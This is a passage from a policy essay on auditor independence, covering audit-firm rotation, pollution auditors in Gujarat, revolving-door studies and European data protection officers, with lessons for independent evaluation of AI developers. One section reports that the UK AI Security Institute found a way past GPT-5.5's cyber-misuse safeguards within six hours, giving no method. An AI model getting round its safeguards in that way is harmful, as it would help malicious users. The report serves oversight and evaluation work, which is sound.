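Much of the evidence suggests that audits are less effective when the audit firm is new to the company. In 2002 Van Johnson, Inder Khurana and Kenneth Reynolds found that American companies' reported profits were less reliable in an audit firm's first two or three years than in years four to eight, and no less reliable after year nine. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent reporting was more likely in the first three years of an audit relationship, and found no evidence that it was more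 likely in long relationships.

But long relationships may look good for reasons other than the auditor's knowledge. Audit firms tend to drop risky clients, and troubled companies may change auditors to find an easier one, so the companies that stay with one firm are more often well run. Italy provides a better test because it has long required listed companies to change audit firms after nine years. Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that reported profits there were of lower quality in the first three years after a compulsory change than later in the new firm's term. New firms also worked more hours at the start. Because the law forced these changes, a company's wish to escape a strict auditor can't easily explain the pattern.

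The United States has twice considered requiring companies to change audit firms periodically. The Government Accountability Office studied the idea, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required, and concluded in 2003 that firm rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence, given the costs and the loss of knowledge. Most of the largest audit firms expected a first-year audit to cost over 20% more. The American audit regulator reopened the question in 2011 and met strong opposition from companies and accountants. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid such a rule. The bill never became law, but the regulator dropped the project the following year. Partner rotation remained in force because it is much cheaper and leaves most of the team in place.

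The financial crisis strengthened the case for change in Europe. Auditors had given many banks clean reports shortly before governments had to rescue them, and some companies had kept the same auditor for generations. Barclays had used PwC and its predecessors since 1896. The European Commission also wanted to reduce the Big Four's dominance of the audit market, an aim unrelated to drift. It proposed limiting a company's time with one audit firm to six years. The law that took effect in 2016 set the limit at ten years, and let member states extend it to 20 if the company put the work out to tender or 24 if it used two firms jointly. Key partners have to rotate after seven years.

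The two systems therefore reflect different judgements about which mistake is worse, as well as different politics. The payments company Wirecard had used the same audit firm for about a decade when it collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing. Germany then abolished the extensions that let audit firms stay beyond ten years, and cut the limit for partners to five years.

The American objections are probably stronger for AI evaluation than they were for auditing. Large companies complained that they had only four firms to choose from, and that some couldn't take the job because they already sold the company other services. Frontier developers also have few qualified evaluators to choose from, and a new organisation would need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Replacing only the lead evaluator would lose less knowledge, and a successor from outside the team would still have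 a reason to reread the old files.

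## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and factory auditors in supply chains

Rotation rules usually let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat had such a rule for pollution auditors, but they still falsified readings on a large scale. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed who chose, paid and checked these auditors. With these changes, auditors reported much more honestly. Weaker evidence from factory audits suggests that familiarity with a site may matter too.

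### How plants bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996 because inspections by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, seemed to be failing. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private audit firm each year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

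The system had several safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. On paper, this was stricter than the American rule on rotating audit partners.

In practice, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the system produced unreliable information, and the regulator reviewed the reports mostly as a formality.

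### What the experiment changed

The study covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. It randomly assigned 233 to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old system.

For the 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, at the same places and with the same methods. The colleges weren't eligible to audit these plants themselves. In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees, the least accurate quarter 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

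This package changed most of the terms in Laffont and Tirole's condition for honest reporting. Random assignment and central payment made it harder for a plant to reward leniency, backchecks raised the chance that a false report would be discovered, and the second-year fees rewarded accuracy.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants still audited under the old system. This let Duflo and colleagues compare auditors' reports under both systems with independent readings of the same pollutants.

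### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particles in smoke from a plant's boiler was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of this limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were above the limit, while the colleges found that 59% were.

The colleges' readings didn't cluster just below the limit as the auditors' did, so the auditors' cluster wasn't the result of plants spending only as much on cleaning their smoke as the law required. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so some of the false readings made plants look dirtier than they were. An auditor who hadn't measured anything probably chose a figure slightly below the limit because it was easy to make up and nobody would question it.

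Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of the smoke readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' checks.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. Part of the average effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

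The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. These plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity more than 70% of the time. For readings less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

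### Why the auditors changed

Nine of 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of 34 in the second, worked under both systems at once. These firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore can't have come just from the experiment attracting more honest firms, which suggests that the change in incentives affected what auditors reported.

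This comparison follows firms rather than individual auditors, so a firm with several teams could have sent its most careful one to the plants where colleges might check its work. Even then, the firm would have been responding to the new terms. When Duflo and colleagues compare the same firms' reports directly with the colleges' readings, the estimate still points to more honest reporting under the new rules, but it isn't statistically significant.

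The experiment tested the package as a whole, and there were too few plants to test each part separately. The best evidence on a single part concerns pay for accuracy, which started a year after the rest. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the new pay began. Something else might have changed at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. Tentative evidence suggests that backchecks also worked on their own, since auditors at plants under the old system reported more accurately after a college had recently checked one of their clients. Higher fees alone probably wouldn't have done much, since auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings.

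The parts of the package probably depended on each other. An auditor chosen at random but paid too little still couldn't have afforded to take the measurements. With backchecks but no random assignment, plants would still have chosen their auditors, so auditors would have had a reason to keep a reputation for leniency. A regulator that copied only one part might get much less than the 80% reduction.

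The experiment provides evidence mostly about bargains and cost-cutting, and little about socialisation. Auditors spent about three days a year at a plant, and an auditor who records 140 milligrams without measuring isn't making a sincere mistake. Duflo and colleagues cite the argument that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The reform made auditors more honest partly by loosening their ties to clients, so it doesn't refute that argument. Pollution readings also leave less room for sincere bias than the accounting cases in Moore and Bazerman's experiments.

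Gujarat's regulator cited the experiment's findings when it revised its audit scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study. The new guidelines required random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work, which were only part of what the experiment had tested, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. India's national rules of August 2025 also assign environmental auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could still undermine auditors' credibility. The benefits may also fade. Duflo and colleagues measured them for only two years and warn that the people doing the second checks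 might start colluding with auditors.

### Factory auditors and what they record

In Gujarat, auditors had little time to get to know a plant's managers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined familiarity as well as pay, using 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors worked for one large company and checked whether suppliers followed international brands' codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages and fire exits. Mistakes in this work can be deadly. In 2012, weeks after auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a standard for working conditions, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

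Short and colleagues compared different audits of the same factory, so the factory's lasting features, such as its industry, don't explain the differences they found. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid, not the brand | 0.6 fewer |
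| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained team member | 0.14 more |
| All-female team, compared with an all-male team | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with an all-male team | 0.43 more |
| The factory's fourth audit, compared with its first | 2.8 fewer |

Who paid for the audit made about twice as much difference as whether an auditor had been to the factory before. The study didn't randomise who paid, but the brands nearly always decided this, and interviews gave no sign that they based the decision on a factory's record.

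Training in auditing skills was associated with more recorded violations, but having a team member with a postgraduate degree made no clear difference. Teams with more years in the job also recorded more violations, though the increase levelled off after about six years. Auditing experience and familiarity with a particular factory therefore seem to have opposite effects. An audit firm can keep the benefits of experience and limit familiarity by moving experienced auditors between factories.

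The results for male and female auditors may partly reflect who was willing to talk to them. Social auditors told Short and colleagues in interviews that factory workers were mainly women, who spoke more openly to female auditors, while male managers could find it hard to open up to women. A mixed team might therefore hear more from both workers and managers.

### Familiarity or real improvement

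Auditors recorded far fewer violations at factories in later audits. Some of this drop was probably real improvement, since managers learn from audits what to fix. Some managers may also have learned what to hide, and violation counts can't distinguish the two.

The estimate for returning auditors accounts for this decline by comparing audits at the same stage in a factory's sequence. But it depends on which audits are included. A factory's first audit in the data can't involve a returning auditor, and first audits recorded the most violations on average. When Short and colleagues left them out, the difference fell from about 4% to just under 3% and was no longer statistically significant. The same happened when they looked only at teams of two or more. These results don't show that familiarity is harmless, because smaller samples make any effect harder to detect, but its true effect could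 be close to zero.

If the effect is real, returning auditors may be concentrating on the problems they found last time and missing new ones, or may have become friendly with the factory's managers. Several managers at auditing firms said that auditors who already knew a factory could finish faster, which saves money but may leave less time to find problems. The lower count could also be accurate if the factory knew what the returning auditor cared about and fixed those things first.

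Telling these explanations apart would require an independent check like the one in the Gujarat experiment. A second team could visit a random sample of factories shortly after their audits, including some audited by returning auditors and some by new ones. If the team found that returning auditors had missed more violations, familiarity would be making audits worse. If it found equally few missed violations in both groups, the factories with returning auditors would probably have had fewer violations.

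### What carries over to AI

The evidence from both kinds of audit is a good reason not to let an AI developer choose and pay its own evaluator, though the rest of Gujarat's reform would be harder to copy.

Random assignment needs a pool of qualified evaluators and some way to make developers accept the result. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and legally required plants to submit an audit, yet around 30% of the plants in the study filed no report in a typical year. AI has far fewer evaluators and leading developers, so a lottery could easily choose an evaluator who lacks the right expertise or has a conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess, and that some may own shares in AI companies. They propose a pooled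 fund that would choose and pay assessors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as AI evaluators would.

Backchecks are even harder to apply to AI evaluation. In Gujarat, a college could measure the same substance in the same chimney as the auditor. No instrument similarly measures whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and two competent evaluators may reasonably disagree. An evaluator whose pay depended on agreeing with a second evaluator might try to guess the second's answer instead of giving its own. The second evaluator may well also be a competitor or a friend of the first, whereas Gujarat's colleges couldn't compete for the work they checked.

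Still, some parts of an AI evaluation can be checked more objectively. A second team could rerun a fixed test on the same saved version of the model, or grade a sample of transcripts without seeing the original grades. Sampling within reports would work better than sampling whole reports. An evaluator that published two reports a year, each with a 20% chance of a backcheck, would face one only every two and a half years on average. If each report was based on 500 transcripts, regrading 20% of them would give 100 comparisons per report. This could reveal lenient grading, but not whether the evaluator had avoided an awkward test. To check that, the second team would also need to see which tests the evaluator had planned before it had any results.

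## Patent examiners, credit-rating analysts and the staff of government AI institutes

Gujarat's reform stopped plants from choosing and paying their auditors, but a plant could still have offered an auditor a job. The prospect of a job can influence someone's decisions before anyone makes an offer, so its effect is hard to detect. Researchers have studied it in patent examination, credit rating and securities enforcement, where records link individuals' decisions to the firms that later hired them. Some people who later joined industry went easy on their future employers, yet those who made the move were, as a group, often more accurate or more aggressive than their colleagues.

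Whether the prospect of a job at a firm makes agency staff more lenient depends largely on why the firm would hire them. They have a reason to be lenient if the firm wants influence inside the agency or wants to reward past favours, but if it wants someone who knows the rules thoroughly, they have a reason to master the rules and enforce them visibly well. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) call these the "rent-seeking" and "human capital" hypotheses in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* Both can be true of one person, who might do excellent work on most files but go easy on the few that concern the firm she hopes to join.

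### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office decides whether an invention deserves a patent, which gives its owner a temporary right to stop others from using the invention. Most inventors hire a law firm to argue their case, and these firms like to recruit former examiners. In 2024 an examiner with two years' service typically earned about $75,000 to $104,000, including incentive pay, while a patent attorney could start on as much as $160,000. The cover sheet on the office's letters names the examiner and the law firm but not the inventor's employer, so both know who made the decision and which firm it affects.

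*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) analysed about a million patent decisions, mostly from 2001 to 2015. The patent office sorts applications by technology and allocates them roughly at random among specialists, so an examiner can't help a favoured firm by picking out its easiest applications. A supervisor has to approve the examiner's decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a "rubber stamp".

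Patent examiners granted a higher share of applications from firms that later hired them, by 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The overall grant rate was 63%. The lower estimate adjusts for each examiner's overall leniency and each firm's overall success in getting patents, so neither explains the 8.5-point gap.

An examiner might still have liked a particular firm all along, or decided to work there after seeing its good applications. To check, Tabakovic and Wollmann excluded the firm that hired each examiner and looked at its neighbours. Someone who wants to live in Chicago can't know which Chicago firm will have an opening, so she has some reason to please them all. Examiners' grant rates were 5 percentage points higher for other firms in their future employer's ZIP code (postal district), more than half the effect for the employer itself. The rates were 2.3 points higher for firms elsewhere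 in the same city.

The leniency was also greater when the job market was stronger. The gap in favour of future employers averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 in strong years. This suggests that the chance of a job offer explains the leniency better than affection for the firm, which shouldn't depend on the state of the economy.

Another test used the location of examiners' universities, since examiners tend to take jobs at firms near where they studied. Examiners who later left for law firms had granted more patents to firms near their old university, while those who stayed at the patent office had not. Examiners attended university before they saw any applications, so the applications can't have created this preference. Local pride is also a poor explanation, because it should have affected the examiners who stayed too.

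The extra patents also seem to have been of lower quality. Patents granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from other patents, a rough measure of quality that economists often use. Examiners also narrowed these patents less. Examination normally adds about 65 words to a patent's shortest independent claim, one of the statements that define what the patent covers. Extra words usually mean narrower coverage, and examiners added roughly 12 to 14 fewer words to future employers' patents.

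Neither measure is ideal, because an invention can be new enough to deserve a patent without anyone building on it later, and the data on claims contain errors that Tabakovic and Wollmann couldn't correct. The fall in citations was also smaller for neighbouring firms and, in some versions of the analysis, could have been due to chance. But the findings on grants, timing, location and quality all agree, which makes this the strongest evidence from any of these occupations that career hopes bias judgement.

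The study is much weaker evidence of drift. It compares how an examiner treats different firms and doesn't follow her sympathies over time. Friendship with a law firm's staff might make an examiner lenient towards that firm, but the leniency wouldn't obviously extend to nearby firms or grow during a boom. The pattern doesn't require a bargain either. Tabakovic and Wollmann think people may simply avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for an important favour.

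Examiners who later left for law firms may have been better than average at most of their work. The patents they granted received roughly 6% to 9% more citations overall than those granted by their colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to read much into this result because it compares different people, but they say it should make regulators hesitate before restricting the jobs staff can take after they leave.

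### Accurate analysts who still do favours

Credit-rating analysts judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and often leave to work for the companies they rate. A 2016 study by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia compared departing analysts' ratings with those of benchmark agencies. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, and those ratings became less informative about the employers' creditworthiness. The effect was modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

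The three found no sign that these analysts inflated the ratings of other companies they covered, whereas patent examiners were lenient towards a whole neighbourhood of possible employers. Perhaps the analysts already had one job in mind. Either way, the finding suggests that they hadn't become sympathetic to borrowers in general.

Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found evidence more favourable to the same career path. She studied 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings of securitised debt (loans that banks bundle together and sell to investors) issued between 2000 and 2009. Of these analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that underwrote deals Moody's rated, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves.

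Kempf measured accuracy by how much Moody's later had to correct an analyst's first rating. A separate team made the corrections, so the analyst had no direct influence over them. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products at the same time were 78% more likely to get a job at one of these banks. The result held when Kempf measured accuracy by investors' actual losses instead.

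This could mean only that banks hired the most talented people. To test whether the prospect of a job also improved analysts' work, Kempf compared the same analyst's performance when the chance of a move was higher or lower, for instance because investment banks were hiring more. A rise of one standard deviation in that chance improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. She also used the departures of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other kinds of securities, since these could signal that a move was realistic. The second method is open to some doubt, because a wave of departures could also lead Moody's to treat its remaining staff better.

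Yet Kempf found favouritism as well. Optimism about a bank's deal made that bank more likely to hire the analyst, though general optimism didn't improve an analyst's prospects. ProMarket, discussing an earlier version of the study, reported that analysts became less accurate on their future employers' securities during their last year at Moody's. This comes closer than anything in the patent data to measuring change within one person. The timing suggests that the coming job influenced analysts more than slowly growing friendship did, as with the communications regulators in Cohen's 1986 study.

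However, comparing analysts with their colleagues can't detect leniency that everyone at Moody's shared. Many people blame inflated ratings from these years for contributing to the financial crisis, and an analyst could easily have been more accurate than their colleagues and still much too generous.

### Enforcement lawyers

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, often leave for private law firms that defend companies against it. deHaan and colleagues studied 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. If those who left had gone easy on defendants to please future employers, they should have won smaller damages, referred fewer cases for criminal prosecution and charged fewer chief executives.

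In cases that involved damages, they won more than their colleagues did. Overall, they did not differ from their colleagues in how often their cases involved criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. But lawyers who went on to firms that did a lot of SEC defence work had been tougher on all three measures. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm with a middling amount of this work, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had won 28% more in damages, and their cases had been 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

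There were also some signs of favouritism. On some measures, enforcement was weaker among lawyers who later joined specialist firms if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if the new firm employed many former SEC lawyers. Most of the other tests for favouritism supported the human capital hypothesis.

The most valuable favour an SEC lawyer could do a company might be not to charge it. The SEC doesn't release data on targets it investigated but didn't pursue, so deHaan and colleagues could examine only cases that had already reached court. As an indirect test, they compared cases with more and less media attention, reasoning that lawyers have less freedom to drop a famous case. They found no difference, which is only slightly reassuring. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) call the research on whether staff departures have weakened the SEC inconclusive.

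### When a job prospect rewards good work

An SEC lawyer who wins heavy damages hurts the defendant but not necessarily the law firm she hopes to join, and she may well impress that firm. A patent examiner who rejects an application deprives the applicant's law firm of a success, and few people will ever know that she was right. The prospect of a job therefore probably improves someone's work when the future employer can see its quality and isn't harmed by it, but it is more dangerous when the work consists of judging that employer.

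AI evaluators are likely to face both incentives, because there are only a handful of leading developers and an evaluator tests most of the companies she might want to work for. She could earn a deserved reputation for rigour and still soften a few judgements about the developer she most wants to join.

This also makes it harder to design a waiting period. Kempf argues that a broad ban on moving to industry would reduce analysts' effort more than a ban limited to firms they had recently rated. In AI the two bans might be nearly the same, since someone at a government institute could easily work on every leading developer's models within a year or two.

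### Staff moves and conflict rules at the institutes

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests advanced AI models. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Both began as "AI safety institutes" and changed their names in 2025. The two bodies need staff who understand how developers build and test models, and developers are the obvious place to recruit them.

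People have moved in both directions between AI developers and the government institutes. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic.

None of these moves is evidence of leniency. A former employee may be fond of a developer or may have left because of doubts about it, and either way will know where to look for problems. Among SEC lawyers, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results between those who had come from private law firms and those who had not, although the data covered only some of their sample.

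CAISI's leadership changed again in 2026. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) relayed reports that Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, would take over. The Commerce Department had reportedly first chosen Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, but changed its mind during his onboarding. Choosing someone from outside the developers avoids an obvious conflict of interest but gives up some inside knowledge, and it leaves open where a director might work next.

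Pay gives staff at government AI institutes a reason to leave, since leading AI developers often pay experienced researchers several times a government salary. The pay gap between patent examiners and patent attorneys is large enough to cause high turnover among examiners. Many AI developers also pay partly in shares, so someone an institute hires from a developer may arrive with a financial stake in that company.

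American conflict-of-interest law covers some of this. With certain exemptions, federal employees may not work on matters that affect a company in which they own shares or with which they are negotiating a job. After leaving, they may not represent anyone before the government on specific matters they handled, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. But they can usually go to work for a company affected by their decisions right away, whereas a senior bank examiner has to wait a year before working for a bank they oversaw. British civil servants may need approval for a new job for up to two years after leaving, and the government can impose a waiting period or other conditions.

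Most of these rules apply only once someone starts negotiating a new job or has already left. The patent study suggests that leniency can begin before there is anything to declare, and can benefit firms that never make an offer. A rule against working on a prospective employer's files would not have covered an examiner who was lenient towards many law firms in the same city.

The patent study would be hard to repeat at the institutes. Tabakovic and Wollmann had a million decisions, each by a named examiner, while the institutes test few models and report as teams. The institutes could still keep a private record of who graded what, which would at least make a later comparison possible.

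### The hold that comes with voluntary access

An institute's staff can have a reason to go easy on a developer even if none of them would ever work there. In April 2026, both institutes tested models before release because developers let them. A developer could stop allowing this, or provide a model too late for much testing.

Suppose a tester cares only about preventing harm. She thinks a blunt public statement about one model would do 2 units of good, and testing the developer's next ten models would do 1 unit of good each. If she believes a blunt statement has a 30% chance of ending her access to all ten, she expects it to lose 3 units of good and gain only 2, so she softens it. She would make the blunt statement if she put the chance below 20%.

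The figures are invented. The calculation doesn't depend on her salary or career, and the developer never has to threaten anyone. This pressure affects the most conscientious people most, because they value future tests most highly. A ban on taking jobs at developers would not reduce it, but a legal right of access would help a great deal, since a blunt statement would no longer put future tests at risk.

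Developers would also lose something by cutting off a government institute's access. CAISI worked with other parts of the US government to test whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security, which a private company probably couldn't arrange alone. A developer that shut out an institute after a critical report would also face awkward questions, particularly from legislators deciding whether to make testing compulsory. So testers who worry about losing access may overestimate the risk.

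### GPT-5.5

An institute's access can also fail without any quarrel with the developer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which was released in April 2026, describes how both institutes received a version representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer requests. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks.) The UK institute also tested the safeguards against malicious cyber use. After six hours of expert work, it found a way past them that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had provided.

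OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. According to OpenAI, the final safeguards blocked all the serious breaches that a separate group of outside testers had found and confirmed.

Transformer argued that the public had only OpenAI's word to rely on, and that such testing is of limited use if an institute can't verify a model's safety and the company doesn't have to listen, though it accepted that the final safeguards might be robust. There is no evidence that OpenAI supplied a faulty version on purpose, or that anyone at the institute held back. The institute's staff found a serious weakness but, however strict they were, had no power to delay the launch until they had checked the repair.

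The finding counts against the idea that voluntary access makes the institute timid. No developer wants a government body to report that its safeguards failed after six hours, and OpenAI published the result in its own system card. The UK institute was also direct about what the model could do, reporting that in one of ten attempts GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute judged that this might indicate an ability to attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help, once an attacker had access. It noted that its simulations lacked many real defences, and the model failed a separate test involving an industrial control system.

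A finding of this second kind is weaker evidence of independence because a dangerous capability, unlike a failed safeguard, can also be a selling point. Sam Altman made this point about a competitor that same month, according to Transformer, when he called it "incredible marketing" to announce that you have built a bomb.

CAISI's results were milder. GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on a set of hacking challenges and a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but when CAISI's experts probed the new model themselves, they saw only a marginal increase over GPT-5.3-Codex. In biology, CAISI's testing didn't indicate a broad increase in dangerous capabilities over a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained to help without the usual refusals.

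The two institutes ran different tests and compared the model with different predecessors, so their results don't show that the American institute was softer. The system card also gives only OpenAI's summary of what each institute found. A fairer comparison would have both institutes grade the same saved transcripts before either saw the other's grades.

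## Data protection officers in Europe

Testers at government AI institutes see an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. European privacy law gives a stronger position to data protection officers, who monitor how an organisation uses personal data, even though that organisation pays them. The organisation must consult its officer and may not punish them for doing the job. Like Boeing's delegates, officers deal with the regulator, but they also deal with the people whose data the organisation holds, who at an AI developer would include its users.

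Two court rulings and a survey with more than 17,000 replies show fairly clearly what the law protects and how often employers fall short. There is much less evidence on whether officers come to see things as their employers do.

### What Articles 37 to 39 require

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 37 requires public bodies, except courts when they are judging cases, to appoint a data protection officer. Organisations must also appoint one if their core activities involve large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health or criminal records. The officer can be an employee or an outside contractor, and several organisations can share one. By 2023 more than 700,000 organisations had registered an officer, according to research cited in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action,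 Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), a report by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators.

Under Article 39, the officer tells the organisation and its staff what the law requires and monitors whether they comply. When asked, the officer advises on impact assessments, which are written analyses of the risks that a planned use of data poses to people. The officer also cooperates with the regulator and acts as its contact point.

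Article 38, *Position of the data protection officer*, requires the employer to involve the officer in good time in every issue concerning personal data, and to provide the resources and access the work needs. The employer may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and can have other duties only if they don't create a conflict of interests.

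If a customer finds that a chatbot company has kept conversations she thought she had deleted, she can write to the company's data protection officer, who can investigate and advise the company to erase them. *Position of the Data Protection Officer*, by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, explains that officers can advise and report but can't give orders, so the officer can't overrule the company if it refuses. Officers also don't have to tell the regulator that the company ignored their advice, according to *What will mandatory DPOs look like under the GDPR*, an article on German practice from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The customer would have to complain to the regulator herself.

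Regulators also depend on officers to handle complaints. IAPP's *Irish DPC discusses role DPOs* reports that Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection regulator, said officers make her office's resources go further because they are "the interface with members of the public who want to raise complaints". "At least that's the theory," she added. An officer who handles complaints well saves everyone time, but one who talks customers out of justified complaints could leave the regulator unaware of a problem.

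### The officer whose job Leistritz outsourced

The first of the two rulings concerned an officer identified as LH. She became head of legal affairs at the German company Leistritz in January 2018 and its data protection officer about two weeks later. In July the company gave her notice, saying it was restructuring and would outsource its legal advice and data protection work.

German law allows a company to end an officer's employment only for "just cause", meaning grounds serious enough to dismiss someone without notice. The lower courts decided the restructuring didn't qualify. Germany's Federal Labour Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a country may protect officers more strongly than the GDPR does.

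In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the CJEU held that countries may give data protection officers more protection against dismissal than the GDPR, which prohibits only dismissals connected with the officer's tasks. But countries can't force a company to keep an officer who lacks the necessary skills or doesn't do the job properly.

An officer's job security therefore depends partly on the country they work in. In a country without a rule like Germany's, a company that resented its officer could eliminate the job in a restructuring, and the officer would probably struggle to prove the real motive.

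Some German legal writers objected that such strong protection for officers puts companies under economic pressure to keep the same officer for a long time. This is a problem if long contact makes officers lenient, because a rule that protects a strict officer from retaliation also makes it harder to rotate out one who has become too comfortable with the company.

### The works council chair at X-FAB

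FC had worked for the chipmaker X-FAB since 1993 and chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. In June 2015 X-FAB and other companies in its group made him their data protection officer. They removed him from that post in December 2017 at the request of the data protection regulator in the state of Thuringia. They removed him again in May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, in case the first removal was invalid.

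X-FAB argued that nobody could properly do both jobs. FC won in the first two courts, and the case reached the CJEU by the same route as LH's. In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the court again accepted the German just-cause rule, but said the rule must not keep in post an officer who can't act independently because of a conflict of interests. Such a conflict may exist if the officer's other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data, since the officer would then be reviewing their own decisions. National courts must decide this case by case.

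Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in June 2023 that the posts of works council chair and data protection officer were incompatible, and that removing the officer was justified (Bundesarbeitsgericht, *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter*, 2023). The court reasoned that a works council itself uses employees' data and sometimes decides which data to use and how (DLA Piper, *Dismissal of a company data protection officer*).

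The CJEU's test concerns an officer's duties, so it would not detect a conflict in someone who had no other duties but had gradually adopted the company's view of privacy. FC's conflict had nothing to do with sympathy for management, which a works council chair often has to oppose. He had been at X-FAB for more than 21 years when he became its data protection officer, but the CJEU did not rely on his long service in its reasoning.

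A company could in principle remove a lenient officer for failing to do the job properly, but it has little reason to because it benefits from the leniency. Thuringia's regulator could spot FC's conflict from his job titles, but it would have to examine an officer's advice over several years to notice a drift toward leniency.

### What the regulators' survey found

Twenty-five privacy regulators investigated officers' working conditions in 2023, most of them using a shared questionnaire. They contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 replies. Organisations sent 15,108 of these and officers sent 2,382, so most of the answers about officers' independence came from their employers.

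| Employer's duty | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Involve the officer in all data protection issues | 23% said they consulted the officer all the time |
| Provide enough resources | 91% said resources were sufficient in surveys of private organisations, but only 66% in surveys of public bodies |
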